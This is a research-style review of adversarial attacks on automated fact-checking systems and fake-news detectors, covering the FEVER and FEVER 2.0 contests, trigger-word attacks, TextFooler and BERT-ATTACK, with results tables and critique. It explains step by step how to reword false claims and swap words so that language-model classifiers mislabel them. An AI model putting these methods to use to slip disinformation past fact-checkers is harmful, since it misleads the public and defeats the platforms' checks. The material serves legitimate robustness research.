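| UCL | 76.97% | 53.78% | 23.19 | 71.06% | 47.73% |
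| Athene | 67.96% | 38.80% | 29.16 | 63.99% | 34.13% |

Accuracy here measures only whether the label is correct, and guessing gets about 33%. The baselines seem to hold up best because they started only slightly above that. The DA baseline lost two thirds of its lead over guessing, while Papelo lost less than half.

These are large losses for rules that a person can write in an afternoon or two. Thorne and Vlachos didn't need to query the systems under attack; they needed only the training claims, which were public. Spammers had similarly used public text from Usenet to compile good-word lists. If a commercial fact-checker kept its training data private, an attacker would have to guess which phrases were common in it.

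### Which rewrites did the damage

Broken down by type of rule, the losses in accuracy were, in points:

| System | Label-preserving | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA with correct evidence supplied | 11.9 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| UNC | 20.7 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| UCL | 21.5 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Papelo | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |
| Athene | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |

Negations generally did more harm. After complex negations, UCL's accuracy was 50.0% and UNC's was 44.5%. The researchers negated only supported and refuted claims, so random guessing between those two labels would have done as well or better.

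Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the systems relied on word overlap. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" shares nearly all its words with the original, so a system that mainly compares words will treat the two claims almost the same. Another possible cause is the annotators' habit of using negation to write false claims. Systems that relied on word overlap should keep their old answers, while systems that learned from this habit should answer "refuted" more often. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show which wrong answers the systems gave for each original label.

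The label-preserving rewrites, which involve no negation, are closer to what someone spreading a false claim would do. They still lowered the scores of the top four systems by 15 to 28 points. Evidently an unusual sentence structure was enough to cause errors, even when the facts, the names and most of the words stayed the same.

The overall scores of Athene and Papelo hide a difference in their answers. For the rewritten claims, Athene mostly answered "supported", while Papelo mostly answered "not enough information". Papelo's usual answer is never correct for a negated claim, which explains why its accuracy on those claims fell to 30.0%. The same answer earned it points on label-preserving rewrites, because some of those claims do lack evidence. Someone spreading falsehoods would much prefer to face Athene, since a "supported" label on a reworded lie helps them more than an undecided one.

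### Retrieval or inference

Any of these errors could come from retrieving the wrong sentences or from misinterpreting the right ones. To separate the two, Thorne and Vlachos gave the baselines' verdict models the annotators' evidence. Even with this evidence, accuracy fell by about 20 points on the new claims, from 87.9% to 68.1% for DA and from 86.9% to 66.9% for ESIM.

The same models lost only 11 points when they were part of full systems. The keyword search had already failed on many of the original claims, which left fewer correct answers that the attack could change. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that searching made the models more robust.

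Retrieval got only slightly worse in most systems. Evidence recall, the share of claims for which a system finds complete evidence, fell by about 4 to 6 points for the baselines, UNC, and UCL, and by even less for Athene. These systems rely heavily on keywords and names, and the rules mostly reorder words and add common ones such as "there" and "which".

Papelo was the exception, with recall dropping from 68.7% to 48.5%. It chose sentences with a classifier that judges whether a sentence supports the claim, so rewording the claim affected both its choice of evidence and its verdict. The sentences it returned were almost always relevant, with a precision of about 97%.

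### Potency and resilience

For the coming contest, Thorne and Vlachos needed scores that would let them compare attackers and systems. The potency of an attack is its average error rate over all the systems, where an error includes missing evidence:

potency = average over systems of (1 − FEVER score on the attacker's accepted claims)

Judges accept a claim if it is grammatical, has the right label and follows the contest's other guidelines. The acceptance rate penalises attackers who submit rubbish:

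acceptance rate = accepted claims ÷ submitted claims

adjusted potency = acceptance rate × potency

The corresponding score for a system is its resilience:

resilience = the system's FEVER score over all accepted claims from all attackers

Suppose two attackers each submit 100 claims against systems A and B, with these invented results:

| | Accepted | A correct | B correct | Potency | Adjusted potency |
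|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attacker | 80 | 40 | 60 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Careless attacker | 20 | 4 | 6 | 75% | 15% |

System A correctly classifies 50% of the careful attacker's accepted claims and System B 75%, so their error rates are 50% and 25%, which average 37.5%. The careless attacker's few accepted claims are harder, but his adjusted score is lower. Over all 100 accepted claims, A's resilience is 44% and B's is 66%.

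Thorne and Vlachos scored a balanced sample of 1,000 rewritten claims in this way, alongside unmodified claims from the same dataset. The rewritten claims had a potency of 62.58%, and the unmodified ones 45.48%. Ordinary errors that the systems also make on unmodified claims therefore account for almost three quarters of the attack's potency.

The researchers then read 300 of the rewritten claims and found that 270 met the guidelines. Of the other 30, 21 used "it" for a person, eight came from sentences too complicated for the rules, and one inherited a mistake from the original. With this 90% acceptance rate, the adjusted potency is 56.32%, compared with 44.12% for unmodified claims. The adjustment narrows the gap from 17 points to 12, although a reader could easily understand most of the claims rejected for calling a person "it".

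Papelo, fourth in the 2018 contest, had the highest resilience at 63.16%, ahead of UCL (58.31%) and UNC (57.16%). Some of that lead probably comes from how often it answered "not enough information", which is correct for a third of the claims in a balanced set and requires no evidence. UCL also had an advantage because its model had trained on some development data that the other systems had not seen. The leaderboard counts the unmodified claims as a second attack, which makes every system's resilience score higher than it would be against the rules alone.

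### Checking whether the new claims were valid

Later in 2019, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues compared a revised set of 61 handwritten rules with two methods that generate rewrites without human effort.

One method replaces nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, then translates the sentence into another language and back to make it more fluent. It discards the half of its output with the most extreme translation scores, since very high scores often meant that the sentence repeated itself.

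The other method, SEARs (Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules), looks for paraphrases that change a particular model's answer and turns them into general rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film". Thorne and colleagues derived one set of rules from UNC's answers to all 9,999 development claims, which took over two months because the number of queries grows with the square of the number of claims. A set based on 1,000 claims took about a day. They borrowed a third set from earlier work on film reviews.

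They sampled 1,000 claims from each method and checked about 100 of them by hand, without knowing which method had produced which claim. A claim was correct if it was grammatical and the original evidence still justified its label. In this paper, potency already includes the share of correct claims, and raw potency leaves it out:

| Method | Raw potency | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
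| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, all development claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| WordNet and translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The method with the highest raw potency ranked last once validity was taken into account, because two thirds of its output was wrong in some way. It picked synonyms for the wrong sense of a word and replaced names with pronouns, so a fact-checker couldn't tell whom the claim was about. SEARs often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted words such as "only". Deleting "only" from the earlier claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica produces a claim that his worldwide sales don't refute. A system that changed its answer would be right, but its new answer would be scored as an error.

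Even the hand-written rules sometimes went wrong. The rule for "X is a Y" turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

Multiplying by the share of valid claims is only a rough correction, because it assumes that systems fail equally often on valid and invalid claims. They may well fail more often on the invalid ones, where the expected answer is sometimes wrong. With WordNet and translation, 66 of every 100 claims were invalid and the systems made about 66 errors. The raw score doesn't show how many of those errors were on valid claims. The number could be anywhere from zero, in which case the attack fooled none of the systems, to all 34.

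By the same reasoning, at least 52 of the 63 errors per 100 claims that the hand-written rules caused were genuine, since at most 10.5 can have involved invalid claims. That is more than the WordNet method's maximum of 34 and the 45 errors on unmodified claims. The lead over SEARs is less certain, because up to 57 of the errors that its best version caused could be genuine. All these bounds are uncertain because they rely on a check of about 100 claims. For the WordNet method's 34%, the margin is roughly nine percentage points either way.

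The paper also redefined resilience as the average of a system's scores against each attack, weighted by the share of correct claims, so that errors on nonsensical claims count less. Papelo came first again with 58.66%, and the other five systems kept their order from the 2018 contest. Thorne and colleagues conclude that the original contest had adequately measured the systems' ability to generalise. That may be true of their ranking, but it is little evidence of their absolute ability, since all six systems had learned from the same claims and could share the same weaknesses.

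The correction for validity suits a contest between programs better than it describes a determined person. Someone with one false claim to spread can read ten of a program's rewrites, throw away the seven that make no sense and try the other three. A method that produces valid claims a third of the time only adds a few minutes of reading for him. He needs to know how often a fact-checking system labels a valid rewrite of a false claim "supported". Neither potency nor resilience measures that, because both treat all wrong answers alike.

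## 2019 to 2020: The FEVER 2.0 contest and the attacks it produced

The 65 rewriting rules were the organisers' sample entry for FEVER 2.0, a contest with three phases. Some teams built fact-checking systems, others wrote claims to break them, and the builders could then repair their systems. The organisers took the idea from *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, a 2017 contest for language programs.

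### The 2017 contest

One task in 2017 was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A breaker had to take a sentence from a supplied collection, change it slightly and submit both versions (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, 2017). For example, "I love this movie!" could become "I'm mad for this movie!" A program that treats "mad" as a negative word gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

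A breaker succeeded on a pair only if the program got exactly one of the two sentences right, so breakers earned nothing for a pair that was too hard for the program. Because the two sentences differed so little, the cause of the error was also fairly clear. The third phase in 2017 consisted only of scoring, with no repairs. FEVER 2.0 added a repair phase but dropped the pairs, which makes its results harder to interpret.

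### Entries and rules

Eight systems took part in the FEVER 2.0 contest: the top four from the 2018 contest, the original baseline and three new ones called DOMLIN, CUNLP and GPLSI (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*).

Each breaker team could submit up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The teams had only black-box access to the eight systems, but they could try out claims on all of them beforehand through a website and have a sample of 50 scored up to twice a day. The organisers checked every submitted claim by hand. They released half of the claims to the teams doing repairs and kept the other half for the final test.

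Three outside teams made valid submissions: TMLab from Samsung's research institute in Poland, CUNLP from Columbia University, and NbAuzDrLqg, a team of Youngwoo Kim and James Allan from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Przybyła and colleagues count only these three, while the contest summary counts five adversaries by including the organisers' own set of rules and a disqualified entry, Papelo. The organisers disqualified Papelo because all its claims had the correct label "not enough information".

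The final results for the other four were as follows, where potency is the systems' average error rate multiplied by the share of valid claims:

| Adversary | Claims in final test | Error rate | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 78.80% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 68.51% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 60.34% | 82.33% | 49.68% |

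The systems' results, with resilience meaning their score on the adversarial claims, were:

| System | FEVER score, ordinary claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCL | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

DOMLIN and CUNLP beat the 2018 winner, UNC, on ordinary claims, but that lead helped little against the new ones. Papelo again had the highest resilience despite a mediocre score on ordinary claims. All eight resilience scores are low, and five are below the 33% that a system can get on a balanced set by always answering "not enough information".

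### TMLab: facts mixed from two articles

The winning team modified GPT-2, a language model that normally continues a text. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, added a second input, a list of words meant to appear in the model's next sentence.

To write a claim, their program picked a Wikipedia article and another article it linked to. It mixed sentences from both as context and took some of the words on the list from the second article. It then gave the model the title of the first article as the start of a sentence, and the model wrote the rest. In one example, the first article is about Remmina, a remote-desktop program for systems such as Linux, and the second is about RDP, a Microsoft protocol that Remmina can use. The model wrote that Remmina is "a standalone RDP client for Windows" but has to run on a Linux system. To check this claim, a fact-checker has to separate facts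 about the program from facts about the protocol.

People also found the claims hard to judge. Two linguists labelled them independently and agreed on only 58.5%. About 73% were refuted and only 4% supported, so the team wrote extra supported claims by hand. One says that K2 is not the highest mountain in the world, and another that a fashion house has a word meaning "sweet" in its name. The team submitted 104 machine-written claims and 51 hand-written ones.

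The hand-written claims probably contributed a lot to the win. The systems had an average FEVER score of 38.07% on the 44 valid machine-written claims in the final test, so they failed on about 62%, hardly more than the 60% for the organisers' simple rules. Every system scored zero on nine hand-written paraphrases, which borrowed wording from unrelated articles. Liu and colleagues attribute this zero to the claims that mix facts, but in the contest's own breakdown it is the score for the paraphrases.

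TMLab's lead also depends on a small sample. If the organisers had rejected five more of its 79 test claims, its potency would have fallen by about five points.

### Kim and Allan: missing names and compared areas

Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker’s Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, wrote most of their claims by hand. They tried six ideas, and the organisers rejected many of the results:

| Attack | Example | Valid claims in final test |
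|---|---|---|
| EntityLess | No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents. | 2 of 5 |
| EntityLinking | Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer. | 3 of 5 |
| SubsetNum | The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh. | 36 of 47 |
| Controversy | The September Dossier revealed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. | 4 of 7 |
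| NotClear | In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem. | 3 of 20 |
| FiniteSet | Nobody has been executed in the Republic of Ireland since 1960. | 1 of 5 |

The first two attacks make the evidence hard to find. The claim about presidents is false because Harvard has eight such alumni, but the claim doesn't mention Harvard, so a keyword search has few useful words to match. The article on the tiger reserve calls the deer "barasingha", so a system needs another sentence to identify them as swamp deer.

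SubsetNum claims came from a template: if one region lies inside a second, and the second is smaller than a third, then the first is smaller than the third. One claim compared Nerva with Madhya Pradesh. Nerva is in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 km², while Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252 km². A system needs three sentences to work this out, including one from the article on Huelva, which the claim doesn't name. None of the eight systems got both the label and the evidence right for any valid claim of this type.

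The other three attacks require careful reading. The article on the September Dossier mentions the allegation about Iraq, and the next sentence says investigators found all the allegations false. NotClear claims state as fact something that Wikipedia calls unclear. Kim and Allan labelled them "not enough information", but the organisers disagreed with nearly all of these labels.

The FiniteSet example shows how easily such labels go wrong. Kim and Allan label the claim that there have been no executions since 1960 as "refuted", but the evidence in the example, that the last execution took place in 1954, supports the claim.

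After the rejections, SubsetNum claims made up more than half of the valid claims, and another 12 were ordinary claims that the team added to balance the labels. Only five valid claims tested missing or unfamiliar names, too few for the organisers to report a separate score. Liu and colleagues write that such claims make retrieval less accurate. That is plausible, but this contest is weak evidence for it.

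### Columbia's seven attacks

The Columbia team submitted about 1,000 claims, more than the other two outside teams combined. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes seven types of claim, nearly all based on existing FEVER claims.

Three types combine several statements in one claim. A conjunction joins two claims about the same subject, such as that Janet Leigh was from New York and that she was an author. Her page says she was an author but doesn't mention New York, so the correct label is "not enough information". A multi-hop claim adds a detail that only a second page can confirm. For example, the team added a description of the director to a claim about the film *The Nice Guys*, so checking the claim also requires Shane Black's page. The third type adds a detail that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

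Two types of attack involve time. Date manipulation uses rules to turn "in 2001" into phrases such as "4 years before 2005" or "in the first decade of the 21st century". Multi-hop temporal claims require comparing dates from different pages. One example is the claim that the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. To check this, a system has to identify him as William Henry Harrison and compare his death in 1841 with Indiana's statehood in 1816.

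The remaining types use ambiguous names and word substitution. The claim "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist" is true of a British campaigner, but a system may look up a different Kate Hudson. For word substitution, a program searched for related words that misled a BERT model, which the team used as a stand-in for the contest systems. The team then removed ungrammatical or mislabelled results by hand.

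The average error rates across the contest systems were:

| Attack | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 129 | none | 55% | 63% |
| Multi-hop | 287 | 88% | 93% | 50% |
| Added unverifiable detail | 50 | none | none | 50% |
| Date manipulation | 258 | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 55 | 98% | 98% | 29% |
| Ambiguous name | 46 | 50% | none | none |
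| Word substitution | 174 | 70% | 70% | 38% |

Except on conjunctions, the systems did best on claims whose correct label was "not enough information". A system that finds nothing useful tends to give that answer anyway, so some of its correct answers may come from a failed search.

### Finding evidence and reasoning over it

The contest summary gives both the share of correct labels and the FEVER score for each attack. On the nine TMLab paraphrases, 43% of the labels were right, but no system found the evidence. On multi-hop claims, 52% of the labels were right, but the FEVER score was 32%. Systems evidently got many of these labels right without the evidence to justify them.

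The difference between the two figures doesn't capture every retrieval failure, because missing evidence can also cause a wrong label. Hidey and colleagues give a better measure for their own system. Before the repairs, the system found complete evidence for 92% of conjunctions but labelled only 17% correctly. For claims with altered dates, it found the evidence for 80% and labelled 31% correctly. The system usually had the right sentences, so most of these errors were reasoning failures.

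The search found complete evidence for only 29% of multi-hop claims and 10% of multi-hop temporal claims. Even when it found the evidence for a temporal claim, that wasn't always enough. One claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. The repaired system found the pages on Bobby Orr and the tournament, but couldn't determine that Orr's birth year, 1948, came before 1976.

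### Repairing the Columbia system

Columbia was the only team to submit a repaired system, and it changed three things. First, the new system chooses up to five Wikipedia pages one after another, taking its earlier choices into account. The old system had looked up "Honeymoon" to check a claim about a record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant. The new one found the pages on Lana Del Rey (Grant's stage name) and her album *Honeymoon*.

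Second, the system chooses evidence and predicts the label together. It makes a new prediction after each sentence and averages the predictions at the end. For example, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii isn't enough by itself to refute the claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya. Once the system also has a sentence saying that he is her husband, the right label changes from "not enough information" to "refuted".

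The third change was a set of rules for dates. If a claim says that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic belonged to the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", the program calculates 2012, compares it with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, and answers "refuted".

The repairs raised the system's FEVER score on ordinary claims from 67.08% to 68.80%, and its resilience on the hidden half of the adversarial claims from 32.92% to 36.61%. (Kim and Allan report an improvement from 32.92% to 68.80%, but that compares the old resilience with the new score on ordinary claims.) On the half that the organisers had released, the gain was larger, from 36.20% to 43.36%. The team could study those claims while making the repairs, so the 3.69-point gain on the hidden half is a better estimate of the repairs' effect.

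Results on the team's own claims from the released half show where the repairs helped:

| Attack | Evidence found, before → after | Right label, before → after | FEVER score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 92.0% → 92.0% | 17.0% → 40.7% | 17.0% → 40.7% |
| Multi-hop | 29.1% → 45.4% | 55.8% → 33.7% | 19.8% → 17.4% |
| Added unverifiable detail | not needed | 48.0% → 80.0% | 48.0% → 80.0% |
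| Date manipulation | 79.6% → 79.6% | 31.0% → 53.5% | 27.5% → 42.3% |
| Multi-hop temporal | 10.3% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 3.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Ambiguous name | 62.5% → 79.2% | 70.8% → 79.2% | 58.3% → 70.8% |
| Word substitution | 65.7% → 75.7% | 33.3% → 29.8% | 25.0% → 26.2% |

On multi-hop claims, the system found the evidence much more often yet got far fewer labels right. Hidey and colleagues suspect that it learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of comparing claims with evidence. It may have answered "not enough information" more often, which would help with unverifiable details and most conjunctions but hurt on multi-hop claims, two thirds of which have a different label. The published figures don't show how often it gave each answer.

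The system did improve on dates, but the improvement is narrow because the same team wrote both the rules that altered the dates and the rules that interpret them. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had a similar advantage. Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that their design may need a separate fix for each new type of attack.

Later work has filled few of the gaps. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that published defences covered only 13 of 53 attacks on fact-checkers. The 13 include multi-hop temporal claims, even though the repaired system still scored zero on them. The newer system AdMIRaL improved retrieval for Columbia's multi-hop claims. Liu and colleagues call SubsetNum and multi-hop temporal claims unsolved, but they also say that researchers have not yet tested fact-checkers based on large language models on most of these older attacks. A current model may well handle the claim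 about the area of Nerva.

### Trigger words as a starting point for new claims

The contest teams needed a lot of human work to write or check their claims. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tried to automate this work. They attacked a verdict model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and gave it the evidence directly, so their results don't measure retrieval failures.

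They first looked for trigger words, single words that change the model's answer on many claims when placed in front of them. This is a white-box attack because it uses the model's gradient. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and the attack estimates the effect of a new trigger word as:

change in loss ≈ (vector of new word − vector of current word) · gradient

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants. The attack picks the word that lowers this loss most on average, without running the model on every word in the vocabulary.

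Adding the trigger word "nothing" cut the model's F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.017. But putting "nothing" in front of a true claim can make it false, in which case "refuted" is the right answer. Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second goal, which was to keep the claim with the trigger similar in meaning to the original.

With that goal, the attack became much weaker. For the ten best triggers meant to turn "supported" into "refuted", the classifier's average F1 rose from 0.060 to 0.702. Most of the original drop in F1 had probably come from triggers that changed the claims' meaning. The strongest remaining trigger was "never", which suggests that the similarity measure still allowed some triggers that reversed a claim's meaning.

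A claim with a stray word in front of it is also easy to spot, so Atanasova and colleagues gave GPT-2 five trigger words and a piece of evidence and had it write a new claim using at least one of the words. Given triggers including "later" and "already" and a sentence about the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry, GPT-2 wrote "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize." The evidence supports this claim, but the fact-checking model gave a different answer.

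On 156 such claims, the model's F1 was 0.635, compared with 0.866 on ordinary FEVER claims. Two annotators gave the claims an average quality rating of 4.63 out of 5, although some, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", are grammatical but make little sense.

The method relied on people to label the claims, because GPT-2 often wrote claims whose correct label wasn't the intended one. The annotators disagreed often enough that a third had to settle the contested cases. It's unclear how much the trigger words contributed, because Atanasova and colleagues report no test with claims that GPT-2 wrote from random words. Those claims might have confused the fact-checking model too.

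### Attacks or a harder test

Przybyła and colleagues are only partly right that the FEVER 2.0 claims were new and had no original versions to compare them with, because the organisers' rules and most of Columbia's attacks started from existing claims. But the contest didn't score the two versions as a pair, so an error on an altered claim counted in full even if the system had also failed on the original.

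The claim about Nerva was written from scratch rather than reworded from an existing one. The systems failed on it because they had never learned to compare areas across three articles. In this respect, the contest was a harder test, and DOMLIN's drop from 68% to 36% mainly shows how much easier the ordinary FEVER claims were.

An attacker can still exploit an ability that the fact-checker lacks. If he knows that it can't compare dates or areas, he can phrase a new lie as a comparison, and he doesn't need to start from a version that the fact-checker caught. A wrong "supported" label would help him most, but the contest's scores don't report those errors separately. They also count errors on true claims, such as the one about Kate Hudson, which don't help him.

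Only one of Kim and Allan's six attacks, Controversy, was designed specifically to make systems label false claims "supported". It exploits articles that repeat an allegation before rejecting it, as articles about well-known falsehoods often do. The final test contained four valid claims of this type, and the organisers published no separate score for them.

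## 2019 to 2023: Automatic word changes and added comments against neural fake-news detectors

The FEVER 2.0 teams wrote or checked many of their claims by hand. Automated attacks on text grew out of research on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues calculated faint noise that made neural networks misidentify pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks behave largely like linear classifiers, in which small effects add up. If invisible changes to 10,000 pixels each move the score by 0.001, the total is 10 points. Words can't be changed by such tiny amounts, and following the gradient may lead to a point between two words where no real word exists. Most attacks on text therefore try real words.

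### TextFooler, step by step

The best-known program of this kind is TextFooler. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested it on five kinds of text classifier, including a fake-news detector. TextFooler can attack a classifier without information about how it works, but it needs a numerical score from the classifier for every query.

TextFooler first finds out which words matter by deleting each one in turn:

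importance of a word = score with the word − score without it

Suppose a detector gives the headline about radioactive dust a score of 0.94 for "fake", and the score falls to 0.70 when "approaching" is deleted. The importance of "approaching" is the difference, 0.24. If deleting a word flips the label, the program also adds the rise in the other label's score, which puts such words near the top of the list. The program ignores very common words such as "the" and "when".

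It then looks for replacements, starting with the most important word. It represents words as vectors, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together, and takes up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (vectors pointing in the same direction score 1). It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, measures how much the meaning has changed using another neural network, a sentence encoder, and drops candidates that change it too much.

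Finally, TextFooler queries the victim with the remaining candidates. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. For example, if "coming" lowers the headline's score to 0.62 and "nearing" lowers it to 0.71, it keeps "coming".

The ranking is essential to the attack. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in short film reviews but chose the words at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% after the full attack.

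### Fake news beside other tasks

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each task. The results for BERT were:

| Task | Average words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
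| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |

Przybyła and colleagues call the fake-news classifier significantly more resistant to attack than the classifiers for other tasks. Two older kinds of neural network kept an accuracy of about 16% on fake news but less than 4% on every other task. The difference is modest for BERT, where TextFooler flipped 80% of correct labels on fake news and 85% to 93% on the other tasks.

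The attack also had to change 11.7% of the words, or about 104 in an 885-word article, and its 4,403 queries would be hard to hide from a platform.

These figures combine attacks in both directions. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the detector label a real article fake and much harder to do the reverse, which is what someone spreading fake news needs. They don't give separate figures. If half the articles were fake and TextFooler flipped every real one, all of BERT's remaining correct labels would be on fake articles, and it would still identify about 39% of them. One possible reason is that swapping in a hundred near-synonyms makes an article read awkwardly, and the detector may have learned to associate awkward writing with fake news.

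The paper reports that, before the attack, all three detectors had 99.9% accuracy on the full fake-news test set but 94.0% to 97.8% on the articles chosen for the attack. A random sample should not differ that much, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

No one checked whether the edited news articles still meant the same thing, either. Human judges saw 100 one-sentence film reviews and 100 short sentence pairs from a reasoning task. They gave the original and edited reviews the same label 92% of the time, and their grammar rating fell only slightly after the attack, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. But an average review needed only about three replacements. Some replacements were wrong, as when a man who "shows" ransom money to another became a man who "testify" it. A news article with a hundred replacements could contain several such errors.

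### BERT-ATTACK: replacements that fit the sentence

TextFooler's word vectors are the same in every sentence, so they don't distinguish between different senses of a word such as "show". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to generate replacements, because it predicts words from the surrounding text.

Their program also ranks words first, but replaces each one with a blank instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the complete sentence and takes the most likely words at each position. Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why they leave the original word in place. If "cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well, but BERT's suggestions tend to stay closer to the original word when it is visible.

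On the same fake-news data, BERT-ATTACK did better than TextFooler on every measure. It reduced the detector's accuracy to 15.5% instead of 19.3%, with 1,558 queries per article instead of 4,403. It changed only 1.1% of the words, about ten per article.

Ten changes are much easier to overlook than a hundred, but they could also damage the meaning more. BERT often scores a word and its opposite as equally plausible, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of its suggestions are opposites or unrelated words. They removed opposites when attacking reviews, where such a swap would obviously reverse the verdict, but they don't mention doing so for news, so "prices rose" could become "prices fell".

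Their human evaluation also left out fake news. On film reviews, judges gave the correct label to 91% of the originals and 85% of the edited texts. When judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%. At least some of the classifier's apparent errors on that task probably came from edits that changed the right answer.

### Retraining and surrogates

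Lowd and Meek's spam filters had recovered almost completely after retraining on attacked messages, but nobody attacked the retrained filters. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data, retrained it, and ran TextFooler again. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on sentence pairs. Li and colleagues got a larger improvement on another set of sentence pairs, from 7.9% to 23.1%. The retrained classifiers still got most edited texts wrong, and neither study tested retraining on fake news.

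An attacker who can't send thousands of queries could use a surrogate classifier to prepare the text. Batool, Canino and colleagues propose this for fake news in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems* (2024), because a platform might treat repeated test posts as spam and ban the account. They suggest simple surrogates such as logistic regression, the method behind Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter.

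Whether this works depends on how well adversarial examples transfer from one classifier to another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial images often transfer. But when a long film review edited by TextFooler or BERT-ATTACK had fooled one classifier, the others still labelled it correctly 71% to 90% of the time. For sentence pairs, the other classifiers were right only 43% to 68% of the time. An attacker with a long article would probably have to prepare several versions, and some would still fail.

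### Other tests of fake-news detectors

Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to make detectors label false statements as true, the direction Jin and colleagues had found difficult. They trained three detectors on statements collected by Untrue.News, a search engine for fake stories. One used RoBERTa and another used BERTweet, a similar model trained on tweets, and both had F1 scores of about 0.83. The third used Flair, a language model that processes text letter by letter, and scored 0.71.

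They then took ten ready-made attacks from a software library, TextAttack, and ran each on about 40 false statements. Their success rates count statements that the detector had already got wrong as if the attack had not succeeded. Leaving those out gives the following rates for six of the attacks:

| Attack | What it changes | BERTweet | RoBERTa | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words, to near-synonyms | 100% | 95% | 92% |
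| PWWS | Words, to dictionary synonyms | 91% | 79% | 69% |
| BAE | Words, as suggested by BERT | 69% | 62% | 77% |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 91% | 90% | 33% |
| Pruthi | Letters, imitating typing errors | 33% | 38% | 25% |
| CheckList | Names, numbers and places | 21% | 8% | 3% |

Koenders and colleagues conclude that Flair is much more robust, partly because TextFooler succeeded on only 66% of the statements given to it. But Flair had already misclassified another 28%. Among the statements Flair had classified correctly, TextFooler succeeded nearly as often as it did against the other two models. Flair's clearest advantage is against DeepWordBug, probably because Flair processes letters, so its representation of a misspelled word stays close to that of the original. BERT-type models split unfamiliar spellings into fragments.

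The ranking of the attacks is also unreliable. With 40 statements, a success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. RoBERTa got between 2.5% and 20% of the statements wrong before any editing, depending on the attack, so the attacks can't all have started from the same statements.

TextFooler had less evidence to overcome in these single statements than in an 885-word article, and the detectors were less accurate to begin with. These differences may explain why its success here seems to contradict the earlier finding that fake news is hard to pass off as real.

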